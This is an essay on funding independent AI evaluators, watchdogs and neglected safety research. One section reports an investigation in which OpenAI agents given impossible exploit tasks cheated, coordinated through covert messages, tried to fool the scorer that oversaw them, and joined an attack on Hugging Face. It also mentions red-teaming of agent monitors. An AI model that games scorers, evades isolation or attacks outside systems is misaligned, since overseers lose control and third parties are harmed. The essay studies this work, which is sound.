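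METR is no longer short of donors. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about an eighth of what all donors gave to AI safety in 2025, although METR may spend it over several years. Barnes had earlier said that hiring was the main limit on METR's work, and that fundraising limited hiring because labs pay so much. Another general donation to METR now probably adds less than the first ones did.

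One drawback of refusing fees is that donors pay for work the labs could easily afford. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both groups found new vulnerabilities. Labs would have good reason to buy that service from a security company. When donors fund it instead, the public gets a published account by people the lab did not pay. A donor should ask how much of the work ends up in that account and how much only helps the lab.

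Redwood's funding is more concentrated. Stan reported a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the headline described Redwood as running on it. With the grant, Redwood doesn't need fees from labs, but it depends on one donor's continued interest.

Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their developers, started with philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy. Several labs have included its results in their own model reports. Apollo may also have earned money from labs since it started, so a donor should ask how much before treating its findings as equally independent to METR's.

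Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It works on how audits should be done but does not conduct them. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, and it said at its launch that it had also received gifts from non-executive staff at frontier labs. METR now refuses such gifts. Accepting them matters less for a group that writes standards than for one that judges particular labs, though standards can also favour a lab.

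### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the fullest public example of what donor-funded evaluators can do. OpenAI chose the evaluators. On 28 July METR published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after an AI agent misbehaves. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and that evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR.

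*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) describes how agents behaved when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

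About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as proof of a successful break-in. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their records to see how they had got the code, so they looked for ways to fool it. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators thought they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check of the agents' records.

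OpenAI did not pay for the work. It supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and it kept considerable control over the terms:

- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. It had found agents using unapproved message boards in training since May, and agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled ones on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. How the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were any good all fell outside the agreement.
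- **Publication.** The investigators could describe their terms freely. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it took out some context on how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, where the private version had over a hundred.

Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 agent records, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete these were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity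 on the board. A lab can't provide this kind of check in its own account, because readers would have to trust its choice of records.

The investigation still had some gaps. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and the investigators could not query. Three people could not read all the text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

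Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to both limits. One thought the method would fail completely if models were scheming together, and the investigators concede that they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them. These objections matter less for the sequence of events, which rests largely on messages and records, than for the explanation of why the agents behaved as they did. Somebody would have to run the model again under changed conditions to find out why.

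The investigators also describe a pressure that remains when no money changes hands. In a footnote, they say they worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the argument for donor funding leaves out this pressure.

Stan gives Redwood's $36 million grant too much credit by describing it as the grant that paid for the investigation. Redwood supplied one of the three investigators. METR, which has many donors, supplied the other two and made the agreement with OpenAI. The grant helped keep an expert in a job that left him free to join the investigation. Donors had paid for that readiness well before anyone knew there would be an incident, and a group that had to raise money first could hardly have started the day after publishing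 its questions.

There would have been some account of the attack even without the outsiders. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day, and the company had engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Donor funding added a separate account of the agents' reasoning and actions, written by people who had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and could list what they had been refused.

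Donors could easily replace the $400,000 in credits, which comes to less than 1% of METR's recent fundraising, but that would remove only part of the investigators' dependence on OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use its models, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), and switched off safety filters that had blocked the analysis. Both were favours from the company under investigation. A donor could help more by paying for tools that let investigators use another developer's model.

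### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They used staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

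Outsiders can do little to check this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, and a safety-minded evaluator might well agree with it, but a lab could use it to justify removing almost anything.

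METR did publish things that Anthropic had reason to dislike. It said that the company's public August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This criticism is better evidence of independence than the headline finding, since a company about to sell shares has little to fear from news that its technology is improving quickly.

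METR's rights have varied a good deal between projects. In its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, described in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether.

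| METR's work | What the lab could do | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all findings confidential | METR did not regard the tests as audits |
| OpenAI agents' attack, August 2026 | Remove non-public information, but not the terms of the work | Removed details of the main model and limited verbatim excerpts |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto publication or remove any part | Removed nothing |
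| Anthropic acceleration report, November 2026 | Remove non-public information, but not hide that it had done so | Removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |

The veto is the most worrying of these terms, even though Anthropic didn't use it. If labs can veto reviews, the public may see only those the labs are willing to release. The right to remove evidence is more acceptable when the evaluator can disclose the removal, as METR could in November. But readers then have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, and a new evaluator with the same rights but no reputation would struggle to convince them.

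One remedy is to let a second evaluator see the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Donors could pay for this evaluator, but Anthropic would have to grant access. Donors can also require grantees to disclose the terms of their evaluations, including who could veto or redact their work. This requirement would cost nothing, though a lab might respond by choosing a less scrupulous evaluator.

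### Whether laws and promises will replace donors

Several measures could turn evaluation into a service that labs have to buy. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A similar bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report misconduct by them. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

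Requiring audits creates demand for auditors on a scale donors could never match, but it doesn't by itself make the auditors independent. If a lab picks and pays its auditor, the arrangement resembles the old one in Gujarat. SB 813's design added another risk, because labs seeking legal protection could choose among certifiers and would be tempted to pick the most lenient. AB 1405 addresses misconduct more directly, but a complaints system works only if someone outside can tell that an audit was bad. Audits under the accord are voluntary, so a company can stop having them.

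The labs have also promised embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with continuing access. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. McCandlish says METR's acceleration report was separate from this programme, and METR expects different terms from those of its October review. Continuing access would fix one of the main faults of the Hugging Face investigation, where outsiders arrived after the event and saw what OpenAI had collected for them.

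If METR supplies embedded staff and keeps refusing fees, donors will be paying for something that a company worth over a trillion dollars has promised to the public. The labs could instead pay into a common fund controlled by a separate body, which would assign the evaluators, roughly as in Gujarat's experiment. This would require either a law or an agreement among rivals. Until one exists, donors have a reasonable case for paying, and they could set an end date for the money so that the labs don't come to rely on it.

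Another weakness of voluntary schemes is that they cover only the labs that agree to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A donor's offer to cover the cost is unlikely to persuade a lab that doesn't want to participate.

### What a paid trade in audits would leave out

If routine audits become a business, donors should stop paying for them. Four kinds of work would still have no natural buyer, and some need money more than others.

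A good public test helps every auditor, including those who paid nothing towards it, so each has little reason to fund one. A firm that depends on lab fees also has little reason to create a test that its clients will fail. Donors have paid for public tests before. Besides Cybench, Coefficient Giving supported LAB-Bench, which testers use to look for biological risks in models before release. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows the risk of leaving this funding to labs. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch did not disclose this until around the time OpenAI announced a high score.

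Public tests already attract large grants. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. AISI also builds tests. A new donor should fund tests for dangers that neither organization has covered, and the dull work of replacing tests that have become too easy for models.

Standards are more urgent. Somebody has to decide what an auditor must look at, whether investigators may run a model after an incident, and what an auditor may publish. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said it had locked away the main model, even from its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. A standard could require labs to give investigators supervised access to such a model. Labs and audit firms will pay to send people to the meetings where these rules are written, and they will mostly want rules that suit them. Illinois's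 audits are due in 2028, and a standard will be much harder to change once firms have built their business around it, so a grant to AVERI or a similar group is worth most in 2027.

Investigations that no lab has requested look like the least crowded of the four. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, and agreed to the questions. Nobody invites an outsider to compare a lab's past safety reports with what later became known, collect accounts from former staff, or test a public model for behaviour that its developer says it has removed. This work doesn't require inside access, and two or three good investigators cost far less than a laboratory. But they can't see unreleased models, so they will sometimes be wrong.

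A donor should probably fund this work at organisations that do not seek access to the labs. METR explains why in its own footnote. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for its next visit has to consider how criticism might affect that access. The drawback of using separate organisations is that the people who know most about a lab are often those it has let in. This still seems better than expecting one organisation both to keep a lab's trust and to criticise it uninvited.

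Someone also has to check the auditors. In Gujarat, engineers repeated some of the measurements, so an auditor who lied risked being caught. An AI equivalent would redo a random sample of evaluations using the original evidence and publish how often the first auditor had missed something. Donors could pay for a trial if one lab agreed to it. Checks beyond the trial would need legal powers, because the labs with the most to hide would be the first to refuse. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the United States set up a body to inspect the auditors of public companies and funded it through compulsory fees on those companies. A similar levy on frontier labs would be a better source of money than philanthropy, so donors should fund work on how to design one.

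## Funding critics of the labs with money made from the labs

Investigations that no lab has requested are one kind of outside criticism. Watchdog groups compare what labs promise with what they do, and journalists report things the labs would rather keep quiet. Lawyers advise employees who want to report a danger, and some nonprofits publish scorecards comparing the labs. Critics can work from published documents, court records and conversations with former staff, so they don't risk losing access the way evaluators do, who need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model.

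Funding critics of the labs costs little, but the source of the money is awkward because most of the large AI safety donors have invested in a frontier lab.

### What critics have done, and on what budgets

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, began in 2024 with one full-time employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. In a funding application on Manifund that year, he wrote that it had run on less than $25,000 since the summer and had about $50,000 in cash and pending grants. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first campaign asked an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The company published an acceptable use policy instead. Johnston admitted the record was weak, and argued that companies might ignore such campaigns until the groups behind them reached a certain size.

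By February 2026 Midas, a tiny nonprofit, was making national news. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes its accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The accusation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and Midas said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and it had no definitive test for that ability. The state's attorney general would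 not say whether there was an investigation.

Specialist journalism costs more. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* found that Coefficient Giving's public list included two grants worth $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes the news site Transformer. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says donors have no control over its reporting. One result is Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, which criticised political groups on the safety side for hiding donors behind a 501(c)(4) nonprofit when their main opponent disclosed all of its own. It's hard to show what an article like that changed.

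The best-known result of whistleblowing at a frontier lab cost donors almost nothing. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, then represented a group of current and former employees for free. But an engineer who finds a falsified test result can't count on getting free legal help. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, though enforcing that protection may still take a lawyer. One appeal on the donation page of *The Midas Project*, to be shared with a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had raised $490 from five supporters. That is only one appeal, not a measure of either group's whole budget, but small gifts from the public won't pay for much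 legal work.

The main scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. A panel of outside experts grades the labs on the same list of questions. Anthropic got the best grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. Tuna and Moskovitz gave FLI $1 million about a decade ago, according to Forbes India. FLI's largest gift was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. It's unclear whether any lab has changed a policy to get a better grade.

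### Subpoenas and insurance

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's representatives came to Johnston's house with a subpoena. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that OpenAI wanted every text message and document Midas had about the company's restructuring. Johnston says it also asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor that Midas had spoken to. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that received subpoenas around the same time. OpenAI issued them as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, whom it suspected of funding its critics.

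Companies are entitled to seek evidence in a lawsuit, and a court can narrow a demand that goes too far. But a request for the names of former employees harms a watchdog even if it never answers, because others who hear about the request are likely to be less willing to talk. Johnston later said that insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation because of news reports about the subpoena.

A legal bill of $50,000 would have used up everything Midas had in 2024. Donors could pay into a shared fund for legal defence and insurance, which small groups could join for much less than preparing alone would cost. The fund would need enough money to fight several cases at once, since OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups in one lawsuit.

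### Whether anyone else would pay

No lab is likely to pay people to look publicly for its broken promises. Governments are poor funders of criticism too, because ministers who want a lab to build data centres in their country have little reason to pay a group that embarrasses the lab. Some officials do attack labs directly, such as the Florida Attorney General, who has sued OpenAI and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state. But prosecutors depend on somebody noticing a possible breach, as Midas did in the SB 53 case, where the state had the power to act on it.

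Newspaper subscriptions already pay for some criticism of the labs. A commercial paper will usually pursue a story about a lab hiding an accident, so a grant to cover the same story might only bring it out a few weeks sooner. Far fewer papers will pay a reporter to spend a week comparing a model's safety report with the company's framework. Grants therefore add the most when they fund this document work, or legal help, which advertising can't fund.

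Critics of the labs can't rely on other donors to step in. Johnston was told that some institutions found his work hard to support because it was so adversarial that it carried reputational and legal risk.

### Errors, lost access and rival labs

Critics sometimes get things wrong, or go further than their evidence. After Fortune published Nolan's article, it changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher up. Midas may still have been right, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the framework's wording was clear. But the charge depended on how to read one passage, and reporters will be slower to call a watchdog back after it loses a few arguments of that kind. Grants to watchdogs should pay for a lawyer and a fact-checker, even if that means fewer reports.

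Collections of documents are safer than single accusations. *The OpenAI Files*, a long report by Midas and the Tech Oversight Project, compiles existing concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership from many sources (Fortune, 2025). Readers who doubt a claim can look up its source.

Criticism might also lead labs to cut off other people's access. In his Manifund application, Johnston named the risk that his work would polarise lab employees and put them off safety concerns. A lab might also retaliate against an uninvolved academic, especially one who shares a donor with the watchdog. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI was fighting its critics in court in 2025, yet it invited METR and Redwood into its offices the following summer. Labs seem able to distinguish evaluators from campaigners, at least when they need the evaluators.

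Any accurate story about OpenAI's failings helps Anthropic, Google and xAI, even if they had nothing to do with it. Suspicion that a rival paid for the story is more damaging. One reader of the post announcing Midas, in a comment titled *Is there a reason it's impossible to find out who is involved*, pointed out that the website gave no way to tell whether the group was a competitor of its target. Johnston answered that the law requires nonprofits to make details of their funding public. But the public version of an American charity's tax return usually leaves out donors' names. Johnston has since said that Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look saintly, and that Midas never took money from him.

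FLI's history makes the same suspicion harder to dismiss. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. In March 2023, while he was setting up xAI, he signed its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His involvement gave opponents an easy reason not to answer the letter's arguments, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong. The best protection against this suspicion is to judge every lab by the same published questions, as FLI's index does.

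### Donors with a stake in the labs

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. According to Anthropic's announcement, Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. These donors, the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons all have or once had a stake in a frontier lab, or have backers who have had one, and together they account for about 80% of the money expected for AI safety in 2026. Most of the rest comes from Longview, whose donors are mostly not public.

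The size of Moskovitz's stake is uncertain. Forbes India put it at $500 million in mid-November 2025, a bit under 0.3% of Anthropic at the $183 billion valuation from its September round. That share would be worth roughly $4 billion at the listing price, ignoring dilution. Protos cites a later Forbes estimate of up to 0.8%, which would be worth about $12 billion.

Tuna and Moskovitz moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, partly, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", but they haven't said clearly which nonprofit. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which their spokesman declined to name it. Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying the shares are "entirely in our foundation", and Berger as saying they did not go to Coefficient Giving. The latest tax return from Good Ventures groups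 private investments into broad categories, so it doesn't settle the question.

The transfer removes the couple's personal profit, but their giving still depends on the share price. Suppose a true story about a safety failure cut Anthropic's value by 1%, or $15 billion. A nonprofit with 0.3% of the company would lose about $45 million, and one with 0.8% would lose $120 million. That is at least twelve times what Coefficient gave Tarbell in those two grants, and the loss could leave less money for malaria charities.

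The personal ties are close as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, got involved with GiveWell as early as 2008 and became a good friend of Karnofsky's. Shultz is openly hostile to effective altruism, but nobody seriously disputes these facts.

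Karnofsky also led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him acknowledging that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do those reviews. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing such donations. Midas refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leadership, but its published rule doesn't mention ordinary employees or outside investors such as Tallinn.

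In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that alarming stories about AI raised the value of Moskovitz's shares, which then paid for METR and its favourable reviews of Anthropic. His post on X drew nearly 5 million views. Protos repeated the claim but said it had not checked it. METR later criticised Anthropic's risk report, which is hard to reconcile with Bass's claim. Protos also estimated METR's funding commitments at $142 million a year by doubling a six-month figure, but those commitments may cover several years.

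The OpenAI Foundation's conflict is much more direct. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company and had the power to appoint its directors. Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Florida's lawsuit names the foundation as a defendant. A watchdog that took the foundation's money and then gave Florida evidence would be helping to sue its own funder.

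### Do donors steer money away from critics?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of that. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most capable models and holds street protests. Other institutions have called groups of this kind too adversarial. Given the cuts Good Ventures made in 2024, Coefficient might well have turned PauseAI down even if Moskovitz had never owned shares in Anthropic.

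Moskovitz's statements also count against the accusation. On the day Anthropic listed, he told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, so this was an unusually public break. But calling for a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than funding a campaign that might bring one about.

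Grants are better evidence of whether donors will fund critics of the labs that made them money. Tallinn's fund gave Midas its largest early institutional grant, but Midas's best-known work is about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Coefficient's funding of Tarbell is stronger evidence, because Tarbell's publication, Transformer, has reported at length on Anthropic's ties to its donors. Tuna, Moskovitz and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India, so a grant to a critic of OpenAI is not evidence of how they would treat a critic of Anthropic.

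Nobody outside Coefficient can see which applications it rejects, so its published grants can't show whether critics of Anthropic fare worse than equally good critics of other labs. Coefficient could let an outside reviewer read a sample of rejected proposals and report whether they do. Outsiders could judge the OpenAI Foundation more simply, by whether it ever funds work that OpenAI dislikes.

### Do grantees censor themselves?

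A donor doesn't need to interfere if a grantee already knows which subjects to avoid. An editor who relies on one foundation for most of her budget may decide that a story about its founder needs another month of checking and then never run it, and nobody outside the newsroom would find out.

Transformer provides the best evidence against the worry that this funding makes critics censor themselves. In its article on Anthropic's donors, it printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed that Coefficient was its own primary funder. It also disclosed that Longview and Jeff Kaufman, a nonprofit director interviewed in the piece, had given money to Tarbell. Another article criticized secretive safety groups and annoyed people on Transformer's own side. But two articles like these can't show what a publication has left out, and the worst self-censorship would probably occur at groups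 too timid to attract attention.

A fairer test would compare how critics treat the same fault at different labs. A researcher could list each time in 2026 that a lab released a model before publishing its promised safety report, then count how many of these lapses each watchdog and news site covered. If those funded by Coefficient ignored Anthropic's lapses more often than the others did, that would be a warning sign. The study would cost very little, and a donor with no AI shares should pay for it.

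Self-censorship may get worse as Anthropic's employees start to give. A watchdog that hopes for gifts from hundreds of newly rich engineers has to worry about what the whole group thinks of it, and if it offends them, it can't win them back with one conversation. Many of these engineers will give through donor-advised funds, which can keep their names from the grantee. That makes it harder for the watchdog to please a particular donor, but it will still know roughly where the money came from.

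### If AI shares fall

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth. Falling share prices can reduce grants. When technology shares fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy cut that year's planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million.

In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures at about $21 billion combined. If the Anthropic stake comes on top of that, it makes up between a sixth and just over a third of the total, and a 75% fall in Anthropic's price would cost the couple 12–27% of their wealth. The loss could be larger, because Moskovitz made his first fortune from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also spends heavily on AI and could lose value in the same crash.

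Money that has been promised but not yet paid is the most at risk. Nonprofits had planned around grants from the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried funded from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and those plans fell through when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Kaufman told Transformer that legitimately earned Anthropic shares are different, because nobody would claw back gifts already paid even if the whole industry failed. He's right about those gifts, but a pledge to give shares next year could still lose most of its value.

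Keeping some of this risk makes some sense for donors who fund an expensive field such as technical research, but much less for those who fund watchdogs. If AI companies succeed because their models are improving frighteningly fast, donors with AI shares get richer as the danger grows. If the companies fail, those donors have less money but perhaps less to worry about. Investors call holding shares for this reason mission hedging. But watchdogs could still need money when a lab is short of cash, because the lab might cut its safety team and hurry its next release, and the people it dismissed would need lawyers.

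### Keeping critics independent of AI shares

Selling shares early protects a donor against a fall in their price and removes the donor's financial reason to protect the company. American foundations pay very little tax on such sales, but they give up any later growth. If the Moskovitz stake was worth $500 million in November 2025 and about $4 billion a year later, selling at the earlier date would have cost charities about $3.5 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, a donor can sell in stages as the restrictions on sales end. A watchdog that receives shares should sell them as soon as it can, because owning part of the company it criticizes gives it a conflict of interest too.

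An endowment would best protect a critic from donors and share prices, but it takes a lot of capital. A group that spends $500,000 a year would need about $10 million if it drew 5% annually. If the group became lazy or wrong, nobody could stop its funding. A five-year grant paid in full at the start would cost $2.5 million and would let the group publish something its donor hated without missing payroll. The five-year grant looks better for most watchdogs, because they are young and the labs change fast.

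Having many donors helps only if their money comes from different sources. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare group, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But twenty Anthropic employees are more like one funder than twenty, because they own the same shares and often know each other. Coefficient now has outside donors, but as of The Independent's report on its name change, *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, they had given mostly to global health.

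EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, takes no more than 30% of its budget from companies, and a gift from a single company can't exceed 7.5% of the previous year's income. A lab watchdog with a steady $1 million a year could apply the same limits to money made from AI, taking up to $300,000 in total and $75,000 from any one donor. A new group couldn't, because a single grant can be a large part of its budget, as a $31,000 grant was for Midas in its first year. New groups would do better to publish every large gift and adopt the limits as they grow.

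Donors who want to keep their AI shares can at least give up control of the grants. Coefficient is too close to its main donors for this, because Tuna chairs it and meets Berger every week to discuss strategy and spending. A separate fund would need a panel with no AI shares and full power over renewals, and its donors would have to give the money irrevocably. Even a small fund of $5 million a year could match both of Coefficient's grants to Tarbell and make ten grants of $119,000, the amount Johnston asked for in 2024. The hardest part would be finding panel members who understand AI well and have no friends at the labs.

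Critics of the labs need so little money that they could do almost entirely without AI-derived wealth. Ford, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations already support EDRi, and Ford and MacArthur also back the $500 million Humanity AI programme. Foundations like these could cover most of the work described here by spending a few per cent of that programme's money on watchdogs, whistleblowers' lawyers and reporters. A donor whose fortune comes from Anthropic or OpenAI would do more good by paying for expensive work that raises less suspicion, and could offer to take over some of those foundations' other AI grants in exchange for their funding the critics.

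## Research that labs have little reason to do

Technical research suits donors who own shares in AI companies, but labs already do a lot of it, so these donors have to find the research that labs won't do. Researchers have looked for these gaps by counting what labs publish and by asking experts where more money would help.

### What the labs published up to 2024

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found by approach. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and searched the companies' websites and a preprint server. Thirty-one papers were about better ways of using human feedback, the ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer. Nineteen were about mechanistic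 interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Ten were about robustness (keeping a model reliable on unusual inputs) and nine were about tests for dangerous properties. These four approaches made up 86% of the papers.

They then asked what a company would gain from each approach through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products. On that basis they picked out three approaches that labs would probably go on neglecting:

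- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety techniques remove it. Publishing such work can alarm customers and give regulators or courts evidence against the company.
- **Multi-agent safety** concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other. It may be hard to say whose system caused the harm, so no single company expects to take the blame.
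- **Safety by design** means building AI in ways that give strong theoretical reasons to expect safety, such as formal proofs. A lab would have to move away from the methods that make it money.

The count missed some relevant work. It left out a paper on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between agents, because the paper's title lacked the right keywords. It also could not include research that labs keep secret. Delaney and colleagues warned that their study could not identify good grants on its own, but Delaney and Guest concluded more firmly in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

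### How the forecasts turned out

The table adds a fourth approach, control, which means safeguards that should work even on a misaligned model.

| Approach | Lab papers, 2022–24 | Forecast in 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Little lab interest | Wrong |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | More relevant, but barriers might remain | Mixed |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little lab interest | Probably right |
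| Control | 0 | Growth if outsiders showed promise | Probably right |

The forecast for model organisms proved wrong within a year. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. OpenAI trained models on deliberately bad advice in narrow subjects and studied why they then misbehaved more widely. Delaney and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method and might continue using it even against the company's incentives. But their analysis left out the values of staff and leaders, which may well have mattered at Anthropic.

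In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers wrote about keeping large groups of interacting agents safe. They assumed that blame would be hard to assign, but the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which now has an obvious reason to study how its agents coordinate. Still, no one is clearly responsible for harm that arises between different companies' agents. The labs have helped pay for a little outside work on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how punishment regulates groups of AI agents. AI developers and philanthropists finance the AI Safety Fund, which has a little over $10 million for all its topics.

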